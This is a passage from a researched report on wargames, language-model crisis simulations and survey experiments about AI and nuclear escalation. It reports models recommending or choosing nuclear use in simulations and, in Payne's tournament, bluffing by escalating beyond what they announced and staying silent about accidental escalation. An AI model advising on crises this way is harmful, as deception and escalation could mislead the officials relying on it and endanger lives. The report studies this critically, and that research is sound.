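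He also surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar incident. They too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so deaths do not explain the whole difference. Russia responded similarly in 2015. It publicly ignored Turkey's destruction of a Russian drone in October, but after Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

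These results count against the first step of Johnson's flash war, in which Beijing treats the sinking of an uncrewed vessel as a serious provocation. But Lin-Greenberg studied American military personnel, and Chinese leaders may see such a loss differently.

Milder responses may also invite more attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft. If removing the crew cut the chance that a shootdown escalates from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but made shootdowns five times as common, the expected number of escalating incidents would stay the same. The Predator in these games had a remote pilot, so they show the effect of having no crew on board, not of letting software decide when to fire.

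A RAND wargame, published as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), gave software more decisions to make. It was set in a future where China dominates its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. All four countries have AI and autonomous weapons. Players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had, and the speed of those weapons then led to unintended escalation.

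Wong, the lead author, had wondered before the game whether machines might destroy each other without anyone caring. She told an interviewer that it was "a different game" after the first simulated deaths.

RAND rightly called the study exploratory. It did not run a second version with slower weapons, so the same players might have stumbled into the same fight without any AI. The weapons also did not exist, so somebody had to decide how they would behave. The game does give planners a mechanism to examine, which is that a setting chosen to look resolute can leave too little time to back down.

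### Players and AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran wargames about a rival's AI in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They played "Green State" in a crisis with a nuclear rival, "Purple State", over a small ally. The researchers split the players randomly into two groups. One received an estimate of how far Purple State had built AI into its military and government, while the other knew only that Purple State had AI.

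The players did not know that CSIS had fixed Purple State's moves in advance. Purple State grew more violent over three rounds and ended by attacking Green State's satellites, warning radars and bomber bases with conventional weapons.

The two groups chose similar mixtures of diplomatic, economic and military pressure, and they rated the nuclear danger about equally. A clear difference appeared only in the last round, when players who knew little about Purple State's AI chose a harder conventional response. Some of them defended this choice as "escalating to de-escalate".

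CSIS takes the similarities between the two groups as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. That goes too far, because the groups differed in what they knew about their rival's AI, and neither faced a rival without AI. The games also had few players, who discussed the crisis within their groups, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

The one clear difference also calls for caution, because CSIS made at least six comparisons. Even if AI knowledge had no effect, six independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false positive about 26 per cent of the time. If the difference is real, it fits Kreps's argument that the most dangerous time is when rivals cannot tell what each other's AI can do.

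In autumn 2025, Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a wargame about a standoff near Taiwan. The journalist Joshua Keating (2026), who describes the game in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, played it in Washington with a group of political staffers and China specialists. They took the roles of the vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. A naval commander asked them for permission to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area. The system had been 95 per cent accurate in tests but had never been used in combat.

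Keating's group switched the system on but insisted that a person give the final order to fire. Every other group also kept a human in the loop, and no group gave that up as the crisis worsened.

The system malfunctioned a few days later in the story and killed Americans on a US ship. The designers had scripted this, so it is not evidence of how often such a system would fail. The players' caution is better evidence, but only of how people in Washington behave in a conference room when their mistakes have no consequences for them.

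That caution contrasts with the cyber game, where some teams were willing to automate nuclear retaliation itself. The players may have differed because Keating's group could gain only a few seconds in defending its ships, while the teams in the cyber game feared that they would be unable to retaliate at all. People may refuse automation when it offers a small advantage but accept it when they fear losing the ability to retaliate. If so, a government's restraint in peacetime is a poor guide to what it would do once it believed that an enemy had broken into its command system.

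Software that only gives advice may delay decisions. Players in the 2024 Carnegie game about Taiwan slowed down to examine the AI's advice, unlike the leaders in Johnson's flash war. That habit might not last, because people question a new tool more than one they use every day, as the Patriot crews' trust in their computers suggests.

A better test would give the same crisis to many teams, some with AI advice and some without. Rautenbach called for such games in August 2025 and suggested that simplified rules would allow dozens or even hundreds of repetitions.

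### Do the games contradict each other?

Some of these results suggest that AI and autonomy speed up escalation, and others suggest restraint. But the games measured different things:

| Game | What it measured | Towards escalation | Towards restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon | Plans for nuclear alert, attack and use | The weapon encouraged attacks on nuclear forces | The weakness alone made teams careful |
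| Downed aircraft | Response to a loss | Strikes after a crew died | No strikes over a drone |
| Autonomous weapons in Asia | Course of a conflict | Machine speed caused unintended escalation | Little |
| Rival's AI | Choice of pressure and targets | Harder conventional response when the AI was unknown | Diplomacy in both groups |
| AI ship defences | Authority given to software | Little, apart from the scripted malfunction | Every group kept human approval |
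| AI advice on Taiwan | Time taken to decide | Little | Players slowed down to check |

Only the RAND game was about machines acting faster than people could follow, while the others were mostly about what people choose when they have time to talk. Both sets of results can be true, since autonomous weapons might begin a clash that no one ordered and leaders might treat it as minor as long as only machines are lost.

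The trouble would then start with the first human deaths, which changed the mood in Wong's game and separated the two kinds of team in Lin-Greenberg's. A navy could use this finding by keeping its autonomous weapons away from crewed ships in a crisis, or by not letting them fire on anything that might have people on board. An enemy could exploit either rule, for instance by putting a small crew on a ship it wanted to protect.

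### Who should play, and how often?

Researchers disagree about whether a few games with the right people are better than many games with whoever is available. Goldblum and Reddie argue that a game played once shows one possible future and gives no reason to think it the most likely one. They also distrust the referees who decide what happens after each move in a traditional game, because referees can steer the game towards the result that a sponsor wants. In the November 2026 podcast *Can War Games Predict Wars?*, Schneider and Kofman discuss why games so often confirm what their sponsors already believe.

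Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that expert players in a game about drones and uncrewed vessels in the South China Sea wanted the United States and its allies to adopt safety rules for such machines even if China refused. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander, worked out the possible rules beforehand, convened the game and wrote the report, so it is hard to rule out that his views influenced the result. The players' support shows that the idea can hold up when experts discuss it, but not that the rules would prevent a collision.

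Repetition has its own drawback, as the online game SIGNAL illustrates. Its three players lead countries that can trade, negotiate or attack, sometimes with nuclear weapons. Goldblum and Reddie, who helped build the game, found some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely.

*Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) explains that the designers borrowed from commercial video games to attract enough players. Most of the recorded sessions came from paid participants, and about a third of the players were unpaid members of the public. If a player's connection failed, the others could let a computer take over that player's country. Critics can fairly ask what such a game shows about how a president and a handful of advisers would act. Lin-Greenberg notes that studies have reached different conclusions about how much experts and non-experts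 differ in their behavior.

Researchers accept these players because of the number of teams an experiment needs. The table shows roughly how many teams give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two versions of a game, again at the 5 per cent threshold.

| Share of teams that escalate, without and with AI | Teams in each version | Total players, at five per team |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 | 200 |
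| 10% and 20% | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 | 38,000 |

A few well-connected researchers could assemble 200 officials over several years, but nobody will assemble 38,000, so elite games can detect only very large effects. A technology that raised the chance of nuclear war in a crisis from 2 to 3 per cent would matter enormously, but these games would not detect the change. Language models could cheaply play enough games to detect such an effect, which is one reason for the interest in whether they behave like human experts. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares the two.

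Wargames with human players do have an advantage over questionnaires. Schneider and colleagues compared an online version of their game with a survey that used the same material. In a check of whether people understood the scenario, 97.5 per cent of players answered correctly, against 73 per cent of survey respondents. Teams also argue, as real cabinets do. One player who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive".

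Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, points out that most games about Taiwan start from today's world, which contains many reasons for peace, and add a crisis. Some of those reasons, such as trade, help explain why there has been no war, so players have to fight in a situation where neither country has much reason to. Better players or more repetitions would not solve this problem. It hardly matters for estimating how many missiles the US Air Force would need, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether China would back down, because political leaders also weigh the economy, their allies and their own position at home.

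Heath would base scenarios on past wars between great powers. The scenarios would include years of growing hostility, many countries on each side and a dispute about much more than Taiwan. This would give players more believable motives. But the leaders in most of those past wars did not have to fear nuclear retaliation.

Schneider and colleagues invented both countries to keep today's politics out of their game, but this only partly worked. When asked, 59 per cent of players said they had been thinking of a real country, and their answers ranged from India and Pakistan to Venezuela.

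### Why 9 per cent is not the chance of war

In the second scenario of the cyber game, 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons. This figure depends on the game's design, so it can't be read as a 9 per cent chance of nuclear war. The designers had put every team on the brink of nuclear war and given about half of them an unusually powerful cyber weapon. The figure would have been higher if every team had received the weapon, and might have been zero if none had.

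To turn that figure into a real probability, an analyst would need three numbers that the game doesn't provide: how often such crises occur, how often a government in one has such a weapon, and how much more or less cautious real leaders are than the players.

The difference between groups is more likely to carry over to real crises than the percentages are. If real leaders were ten times as cautious as the players, the rates of nuclear use would fall, but leaders with the cyber weapon might still be more tempted than leaders without it. The ranking would change only if the real situation added something that affected one group more than the other. Fear could do that, because a president who learned that an enemy might be able to block retaliation would be deciding with real cities at stake, and might be less calm than the players were.

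## Language models in simulated crises

Language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can play the same nuclear crisis hundreds of times in a few hours, which officials cannot do. Several research teams have tried this since 2024. The models used nuclear weapons in almost every game in some studies and in fewer than 2 per cent of answers in others, and much of that gap comes from how the researchers set up the games.

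### The 2024 studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) invented a world of eight countries, each controlled by a copy of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from a list of 27 actions, from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. Another model then summarised the consequences for the next day. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (no initial conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

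They scored actions from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. These are the results when no conflict had begun:

| Model | Violent non-nuclear actions | Nuclear strikes | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
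| Llama 2 Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 base model | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

The score can mislead because it adds up actions, so a country that makes many hostile gestures can outscore one that does little except launch a missile. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama 2 Chat, although GPT-4 attacked nobody and Llama 2 Chat sometimes used nuclear weapons.

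The base model is GPT-4 before its developer trained it to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear strikes made up 7.1 per cent of its actions, close to the 7.4 per cent expected from a player choosing at random, since two of the 27 possible actions were nuclear strikes. The match may be a coincidence, because the base model sent messages far more often than a random player would. Still, the figure may reflect poor performance at the task more than aggression.

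Even in the scenario that began peacefully, one country's instructions gave it the goal of regaining its historic borders "by all available means", including military intervention. Rivera and colleagues acknowledged that they had not sufficiently studied how the models behave without conflicting goals.

*Human vs. Machine* compared language models with human players, which Rivera's team had not done. In its game, an American aircraft carrier group faces many Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and a new AI-enabled weapon later misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated whole teams in the same game, which had no nuclear options.

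GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. Even GPT-3.5's result is weak evidence of similarity, because "about as often" means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they could have missed a moderate one.

The models were also poor at imitating particular people. Describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what the team did. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told them to.

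The president's instructions were to protect American lives first, then limit damage to the ships, then avoid escalation. Unexpectedly, adding these instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the Chinese boats. The instructions could be read as allowing this because they put avoiding escalation last, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not react the same way.

### Payne's tournament

The best-known study since then used much more capable models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went as follows:

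1. Each model assessed the situation, including how far it could trust the opponent's signals.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would really do. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.
4. The program revealed both actions at the same time and shifted territory towards the side that had escalated further.
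5. Any action at or above nuclear signalling had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which moved it one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

The separate signals allowed the models to bluff. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At higher levels, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases, and its opponents did not adapt.

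The next table shows how often each model reached each level. Each percentage is out of 14, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical nuclear level in 95 per cent of the games. Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons at all, did little to restrain the models. But his count includes every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are threats to launch a strategic attack. A model that made such a threat without firing anything would count as having used tactical weapons, so the true rate of use may be lower.

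#### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one in six of its open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. It showed restraint when more turns were to come, and its opponents increasingly discounted its threats, but it attacked as the deadline approached.

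GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in nine of 13 separate games, including all eight with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, the probability that all eight would be among those nine is about 1 in 140, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the pattern.

The deadline may still not be the cause, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the models were told that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and in another that defeat would mean the end of the regime. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects, but he reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when told that its survival depended on striking first. The cleanest test would be to run each scenario with and without the deadline, changing nothing else.

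If the deadline is the cause, it matters for safety testing, because a tester who ran only open-ended crises would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was cautious.

#### Accidents and concessions

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of the accident rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the program raised both to an all-out attack. The 14 per cent in GPT-5.2's row is therefore entirely accidental escalation, although the model had already climbed to within three steps of all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been told that the enemy was about to strike.

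Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. That frequency follows from the rule, since a game with ten nuclear-level actions, each with a 10 per cent risk of an accident, has a 65 per cent chance of at least one. The models' behaviour afterwards is more informative. No model told its opponent that the escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted them to consider saying so, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Gromyko had worried about the same misreading between bomber crews in 1958.

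Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of decisions. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give way.

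Payne's scoring rule is a simpler explanation. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, so conceding could only lose territory, and the game awarded nothing for peace. Because one side's gain was always the other's loss, the two sides lacked the shared interest in peace that makes strategic stability possible. Schelling's burglar game has that shared interest, since both sides do best if neither shoots. GPT-5.2 described territory as "the only victory metric". The same rule may explain why opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

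The rule cannot fully explain the results, because models behaved differently under the same rule. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic attack within 16 turns.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026, a team from CSIS and the AI data company Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 151 short scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation, and gave them to eight American and Chinese models. They varied the country that the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

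In the escalation scenarios, a model recommends one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. A model choosing at random would have done so 40 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the nuclear answers were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time.

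Payne's 95 per cent is for whole games and the benchmark's figure is for single answers, so the two conflict less than they seem to. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. An opponent who also escalates and a scoring rule that rewards escalation could account for much of the remaining gap.

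The models often contradicted themselves. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. For 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee caution.

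The models' answers depended more on which country they were advising than on how the scenario was worded. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increased the share by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the differences between countries may be accurate, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues say that their design cannot separate such knowledge from bias.

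A model's behaviour in a crisis also did little to predict how often it would cooperate on arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Tests of crisis stability may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would affect arms race stability.

Some of that apparent hostility to arms control came from the question format, which allowed only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate". When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so we don't know whether experts would have threatened nuclear force in more or fewer than 23 per cent of cases.

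### Games in which models found a way out

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected their models to escalate but at first could not get them to. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a simulated border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The models set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The crisis included demonstrations of nuclear weapons but stopped short of war.

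League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Both sides again backed away from war, this time without the demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and both countries used nuclear weapons.

Deterrence theory would predict a similar effect in human players, so a president under the same order to win the dispute might also escalate. The order makes an unresolved peace less valuable. With Schelling's numbers, Ellsberg's critical risk, the probability of being attacked above which it is better to strike first, is 50 per cent. If the value of an unresolved peace fell from 1 to 0.6 and nothing else changed, the critical risk would fall to about 17 per cent.

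The evidence is thin because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways: the models could choose their moves freely, and they had no set goal. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article by Leo Keay for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes hundreds of runs set in more realistic wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030. Countries tended to turn to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war, well before their own survival was in doubt, and nuclear use usually stayed limited. Keay notes that human tabletop exercises led him to similar conclusions. This agreement offers only limited support for the results, because he had built insights from such exercises into the scenarios and given the model lessons from wargames.

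### Four explanations and how to separate them

Researchers have offered at least four explanations for why models escalate. They can all be partly true, but they call for different remedies.

#### Training text

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that models learn about nuclear crises from writing that is mostly about threats and resolve. Much less has been published on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while their private doubts rarely appear in training data. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2024 and said it needed testing.

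Some evidence suggests that associations in the training text matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examined whether associations specific to one language could strengthen restraint. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Safety training is an unlikely explanation. Earlier research found that prompts in other languages could get around it, which would suggest less restraint in Japanese.

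A developer could test the explanation directly by making two copies of a partly trained model. It would train one further on deterrence theory and the other on the same amount of writing about diplomacy and ending wars, then finish training both in the same way. If the two copies played the same game differently, the text would be the cause.

#### Rules that reward winning

League and Dawson suspect the game itself. Sorting the games by their two main differences shows what is missing:

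| | Players set their own goals | The game sets a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Players write their own moves | No war (League and Dawson, first two versions) | Nuclear use (League and Dawson, third version) |
| Players choose from a menu | Little tested | Tactical level reached in 95% of games (Payne) |

League and Dawson propose to fill in all four cells with one model and one scenario, which they expect to take a few hundred runs.

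A further version of Payne's game should change the scoring, perhaps by awarding both sides points for a settlement and deducting points from both for any nuclear strike. If the models then began to make concessions, the original rules would probably explain why they had refused to before. If they still refused, Payne's worry about training would be much more plausible.

#### The model's disposition

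Payne thinks the models differ in character, and that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from the training stage in which people rate a model's answers. He believes this training sets a high threshold for escalation, which the model can still cross when defeat is imminent. He also sees a similar pattern in an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which an older generation of Google's models was ruthless and OpenAI's were cooperative.

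Differences between models under identical rules are good evidence that something about the model affects its behavior, but they do not show a stable disposition, which would have to persist across different games. Jensen and colleagues found that models that behaved alike in one area of nuclear policy often differed in another.

Researchers could keep the game and the wording fixed and change only the model. Comparing versions of one model from before and after the final stages of training would test Payne's explanation most directly, though usually only the developer has both versions. Researchers would then need to repeat the comparison in several unrelated games to see whether the ranking held.

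#### The wording of the prompt

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model. They added fewer than 50 words to the original prompt of about 1,800 words. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28 per cent. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

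They also reduced the randomness with which the model picks its words, which lowered the score by 48 per cent. Some of the escalation in these games may therefore come from a model occasionally picking an unlikely option by chance.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result supports a narrower claim, that users can make a model's advice less escalatory by asking for less escalation. The same flexibility would let other users make the advice more escalatory, deliberately or by accident. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so it cannot show whether the less escalatory advice was better.

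To separate the effect of wording from that of goals, researchers could write dozens of prompts that state the same goals and rules in different words, and see how much the results vary. They could also delete Payne's more dramatic sentences one at a time. If removing the warning of "certain destruction" stopped the nuclear strikes, with the deadline and scoring unchanged, the wording would be the best explanation.

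### Leaders or advisers?

Panda and Reddie's main criticism would apply even if these experiments identified the cause. They argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure, and that people still control nuclear weapons. Games between models provide data about the models but very little about how leaders would behave.

A method that cannot distinguish a team of pacifists from a team of sociopaths is unlikely to capture the difference between two presidents. More repetitions would not help. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong weight.

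League and Dawson reply that leaders may soon make decisions together with AI, so the models' tendencies would influence those decisions. They would widen the definition of a wargame to cover any decision-maker, human or not. The prospect of shared decisions is a good reason to study models, but it suggests a different experiment from Payne's. His models played heads of government who could order a nuclear strike themselves, whereas an adviser drafts options for somebody else to choose from.

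A closer test would put a model on the staff of a human team and record what it recommended, what it left out and what the team then did. Researchers study separately, with survey experiments, whether people follow such advice. The test would also need to use the exact system that a government planned to install, including its instructions and documents, since adding fewer than 50 words cut escalation by more than half in Elbaum and Panter's game.

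Developers have since replaced the models in all of these studies with newer ones, as Payne expected. His percentages describe models that a defence ministry would be unlikely to choose today, and their successors may or may not share GPT-5.2's sensitivity to deadlines. Payne, Rivera's team and Jensen's team have all published their materials, so a government could easily run the same crises on each new model before letting it advise anyone.

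## Survey experiments and expert forecasts

People in government will still decide whether to follow a language model's advice, and how to respond if a rival puts a machine in charge of its nuclear weapons. Researchers can study both decisions with survey experiments, which use random assignment, as experimental wargames do, but can reach thousands of people.

### A threat that nobody can call off

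Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are hard to believe because a state that carries one out risks its own destruction. Suppose that Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. For NATO, a successful intervention is worth 1, staying out is worth 0, and a nuclear strike is worth −20. NATO expects to gain from intervening if it puts the chance of a strike below about 5 per cent. It may well put the chance lower than that if Russia's leaders would have to order the strike themselves, knowing that NATO could retaliate.

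Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car, as long as the other driver sees it in time. A government could do something similar by handing the launch decision to a computer. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter, who writes that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

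The same logic applies to retaliation. Leaders whose country has already been destroyed gain nothing by destroying another, so an attacker might hope they would not retaliate. A system like the Soviet Perimeter makes that hope less reasonable. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for general readers, Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter fundamentally defensive. They worry that a state could use automation offensively, to keep others from rescuing a country it has invaded.

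### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on the British public and on members of Parliament (MPs). Their scenario is set in 2030, after a Russian invasion of Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. One group read that Putin would make the final decision. The other read that a computer would make the final decision, and that Russia's AI would launch automatically when its warning systems detected a NATO attack. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

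For a second survey, Schwartz and Horowitz deleted the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. The MPs saw this milder wording, and each read both versions in random order.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of a strike if NATO crosses the line | 12 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
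| Willingness to cross the line | Lower with automation | No clear difference | Support 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of a strike by mistake | 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No clear difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of the people who faced the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11 per cent of those who faced the human one. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents supported crossing it.

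In theory, automating a threat makes it more believable, which makes people more likely to back down. The second and third surveys each found only one of these effects. The public in 2024 found the automated threat more believable but was not clearly more willing to give way. The MPs were more willing to give way, even though they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they expected voters to forgive them for backing down against an unprecedented machine. The surveys did not test either explanation. The nine-point difference among the 117 MPs also amounts to only ten or eleven people.

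Stating a nuclear threat explicitly may matter more than automating it. An earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), also reports how people responded to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first survey, 35 per cent of people thought a Russian nuclear strike was likely if NATO ignored the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not. A leader could therefore get much of the benefit of an automated threat with an explicit threat that is not automated.

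The experiments also removed the hardest problem for a leader making such a threat, which is proving that the machine is real. Respondents were told that their own intelligence agencies had confirmed it was switched on. In a real crisis, outsiders could hardly verify that a program had no hidden override, and its owner would have a strong reason to keep one. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubts could weaken the threat, but expect even an uncertain claim to have some effect.

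### Credibility against accidents

A threat works by making one choice more dangerous than another. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a strike by 12 points if NATO crossed the line, but it also raised the perceived chance of a mistaken strike by 13 points if NATO stayed out. Staying out therefore reduced the perceived risk by about as much with automation as without it. If respondents had weighed only these two risks, automation would not have made them more willing to back down.

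Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident might itself push the target to give way. Giving way for that reason makes sense only if it ends the danger. If Russia kept the system running to protect its hold on Estonia, NATO would still face the risk of a mistaken launch after conceding.

The owner of the machine takes on a larger risk too. Assume that NATO would intervene 47 per cent of the time against a human threat and 38 per cent of the time against an automated one, which is the nine-point difference found among MPs. Assume also that a human leader would carry out the threat in one case out of ten, while the machine always would. The chance of a nuclear strike is then:

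- with a human in charge: 0.47 × 0.1 = 4.7 per cent
- with the machine in charge: 0.38 × 1 = 38 per cent

Automation makes intervention slightly less likely but a nuclear strike eight times more likely, not counting accidents. It would have to cut the chance of intervention from 47 per cent to below 5 per cent just to keep the risk of a nuclear strike the same. A cautious leader would not choose automation on these terms, but one who was sure that NATO would back down might.

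Schwartz and Horowitz stress that they are not recommending such systems. They had expected automation to have other drawbacks for the country using it, such as greater British support for military spending, but found no significant difference between the automated and human threats on this point. They think any nuclear threat made opinion so hostile that automation could add little.

### Following a machine's advice

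Militaries are much more likely to use AI for advice than to let it launch weapons. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people respond to such advice in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The task was to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail:

1. Participants practised on five aircraft, with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they had been right.
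2. They then judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden.
3. After most answers, they received a second opinion from either an AI or a human analyst, described as thoroughly tested or as still in testing. The opinion was right about half the time, at random.
4. They could then keep their answer or change it.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a modest background and 16 per cent for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this.

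The drop at the top of the scale is based on few people. Three-quarters of the 9,000 participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale that ran to about 0.9, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer is also sometimes reasonable. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to welcome a second opinion.

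Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. The AI was wrong in only about half of those rounds, so when it was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent.

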